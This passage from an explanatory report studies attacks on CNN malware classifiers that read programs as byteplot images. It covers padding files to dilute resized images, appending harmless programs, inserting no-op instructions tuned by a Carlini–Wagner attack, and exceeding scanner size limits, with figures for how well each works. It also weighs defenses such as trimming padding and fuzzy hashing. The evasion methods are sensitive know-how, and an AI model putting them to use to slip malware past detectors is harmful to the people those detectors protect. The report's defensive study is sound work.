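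The results for noise suggest that some information about the family survived. The resizing network labelled every noise-padded file as one of three families, the rarest of which makes up about 9.5% of the malware in Khormali and colleagues' counts. If the labels had been unrelated to the true families, at least about 9.5% of them would have been correct. Only 4.3% were, so the network was still responding to differences between families, but in a misleading way.

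A bachelor's thesis gives more direct evidence that unfamiliar images can cause such a collapse. Mitu (2026), in *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?*, used 10,010 byteplots from 14 equally large classes, two of which contained harmless programs. Networks trained separately at each size stayed above 99% accuracy even at 8×8 pixels. With nearest-neighbour resizing, a network trained on 2×2 images still scored 94%.

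Mitu then tested networks trained at 224×224 on byteplots that had been shrunk and enlarged again. With bilinear or bicubic resizing, accuracy was close to chance once the intermediate image was 48×48 or smaller. A 48×48 image has 2,304 pixels, far more than the 64 that were enough for a network trained on such resized images, so the information was still there, but the networks had not learned to use it in that form.

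Tănăsescu (2026), in *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations*, found a similar pattern for other image changes. A network that classified ordinary byteplots almost perfectly failed when the images were rotated even slightly, but it regained much of its accuracy after training on a set with a quarter of its images distorted.

By this comparison, the 600 pixels left in the padded example could be enough for a network trained on padded files. However, Tănăsescu's dataset, which appears to be the same as Mitu's, is synthetic, and its families may be easier to separate than real ones. Mitu also shrank whole byteplots, while padding to a fixed size leaves small programs with fewer pixels than large ones. Training the resizing network on padded files would show how much of its failure came from unfamiliarity with them. But training could not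 recover a small program that a fixed kernel had skipped entirely.

### Cutting the padding off

The padding in Peters and Farhat's test is easy to remove, as they acknowledge. A Windows program's header records where each section begins and ends. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) explains that bytes added outside the sections don't affect how the program runs. A defender can use the header to find these bytes and delete them before making the byteplot. *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes this among three steps for cleaning files before classification.

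Another approach is to read only the start of each file. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) fills a 224×224 image with the first 50,176 bytes and ignores the rest, so padding at the end of a longer file has no effect. But this would also discard 96% of the 1.19 MB program, and an attacker could try to keep anything suspicious out of the first 50 kB.

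Trimming also fails if the attacker puts the useless data in a new section and lists that section in the header, because the data then looks like part of the program. Abusnaina and colleagues point out that identifying such a section requires analysing in detail how the program works, or running it, which takes too long on an ordinary user's computer. Their own detector analyses the sections separately and combines the results. It scored 88.32% on a measure where guessing gets 50%, and 88.19% under a combination of attacks that altered the files.

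Peters and Farhat tested their patch model only on data added at the end of the file, but they expect it to handle data added anywhere, because the order of the patches does not affect the average.

### Choosing what to add

Other attackers add data chosen to make the classifier commit a particular error. Khormali and colleagues first tried standard image attacks, including FGSM and DeepFool, on byteplots of Windows programs. The network misclassified more than 99% of the altered images, but the attacks changed at least 71% of the pixels, and none of the resulting programs would run. Even a small change in brightness, which would be harmless in a photograph, can turn one program instruction into another.

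They then left the malware intact and appended a complete harmless program to it. The next table gives the results for Windows malware.

| Size of the appended program | Labelled harmless | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 MB | 56.1% | 76.2% |
| 1.4 MB | 37.8% | 90.2% |
| 3.5 MB | 63.0% | 89.3% |
| 4.4 MB | 73.5% | 98.9% |

Larger additions generally worked better, as expected if they work by dilution. But the network classified malware as harmless less often with the 1.4 MB program added than with the 1.2 MB one, so the content evidently mattered as well as the size. This attack needed far less data than Peters and Farhat's 100 MB, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the network's weights.

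Peters and Farhat overstate the result when they write that Khormali and colleagues cancelled the effect of such attacks by training on adversarial examples. The experiment covered only the image attacks that broke the programs, and its results were mixed. On Windows files, training reduced FGSM's success rate from 99% to 9%, but DeepFool still succeeded 83% of the time.

Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, designed an attack that trimming can't remove. Between the program's real instructions, they inserted others that have no overall effect, such as adding zero to a number or copying a value onto itself. Their software first left eight bytes of space per instruction, then used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the pixel values for those spaces that would best fool the network. Most such values would not form harmless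 instructions, so the software replaced them with the closest sequence that did. If the network still recognised the malware, the software repeated the process, up to ten times.

The attack succeeded on 172 of 174 programs from one family, which had about 600 instructions each, and took 78 seconds per program on average. It also succeeded on 9 of 11 programs with more than 200,000 instructions, but altering one of these could take about six hours. The smaller programs grew by only 36% on average, so the attack relied on carefully chosen bytes rather than dilution. It also required full access to the network. Attacking this network was a weak test of how real detectors would perform, because the researchers had only about 150 harmless programs to train it on.

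### Files can keep growing

Unlike a perturbed photograph, a padded program only has to keep working, so no perturbation budget limits how much the attacker adds. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* notes that appended bytes leave the original program's features unchanged, and those features can still influence the classifier. Resizing greatly reduces this disadvantage for the attacker, because every added byte shrinks the original program's share of the image.

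When the resizing uses a fixed bilinear kernel, lengthening a program's file to about 450 times its original size leaves no trace of the program in the shrunken image. The 1.19 MB program's file would have to grow to about 530 MB.

Peters and Farhat note that many security tools reject or skip large files, so the size of such a file can keep it from being examined, though it may also look suspicious. YARA, a widely used tool that finds malware by its patterns, had a file size limit of 64 MB, and attackers have padded real malware to exceed such limits. But Peters and Farhat describe the technique as rare, and doubt that protection against it always justifies using a full-resolution model.

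A second detector of a different type might catch malware that the resizing classifier misses. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* that files altered to fool one detector were generally less effective against others. They give ssdeep as an example of such a detector. It divides a file into blocks and computes a short code for each. If an attacker adds data to the end of the file, the codes for the earlier blocks should still match those of the known malware.

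This works for modest additions, but ssdeep's blocks grow with the file. According to Salman and colleagues' formula, ssdeep divides a file into about 64 blocks, so each block of a 100 MB file would hold about 1.6 MB. The whole 1.19 MB program could fit into the first block with some of the padding, leaving no separate block to match.

Salman and colleagues also found that heavy alterations can reveal the technique behind them. A file made almost entirely of zeros is easy to flag, but random noise is harder to tell from the compressed or encrypted data in ordinary files. Rejecting large files would limit dilution without having to judge their contents, but the size limit would have to be low. Even with a 64 MB limit, the 1.19 MB program could be reduced to less than 2% of the byteplot, or about four of the 224 rows.
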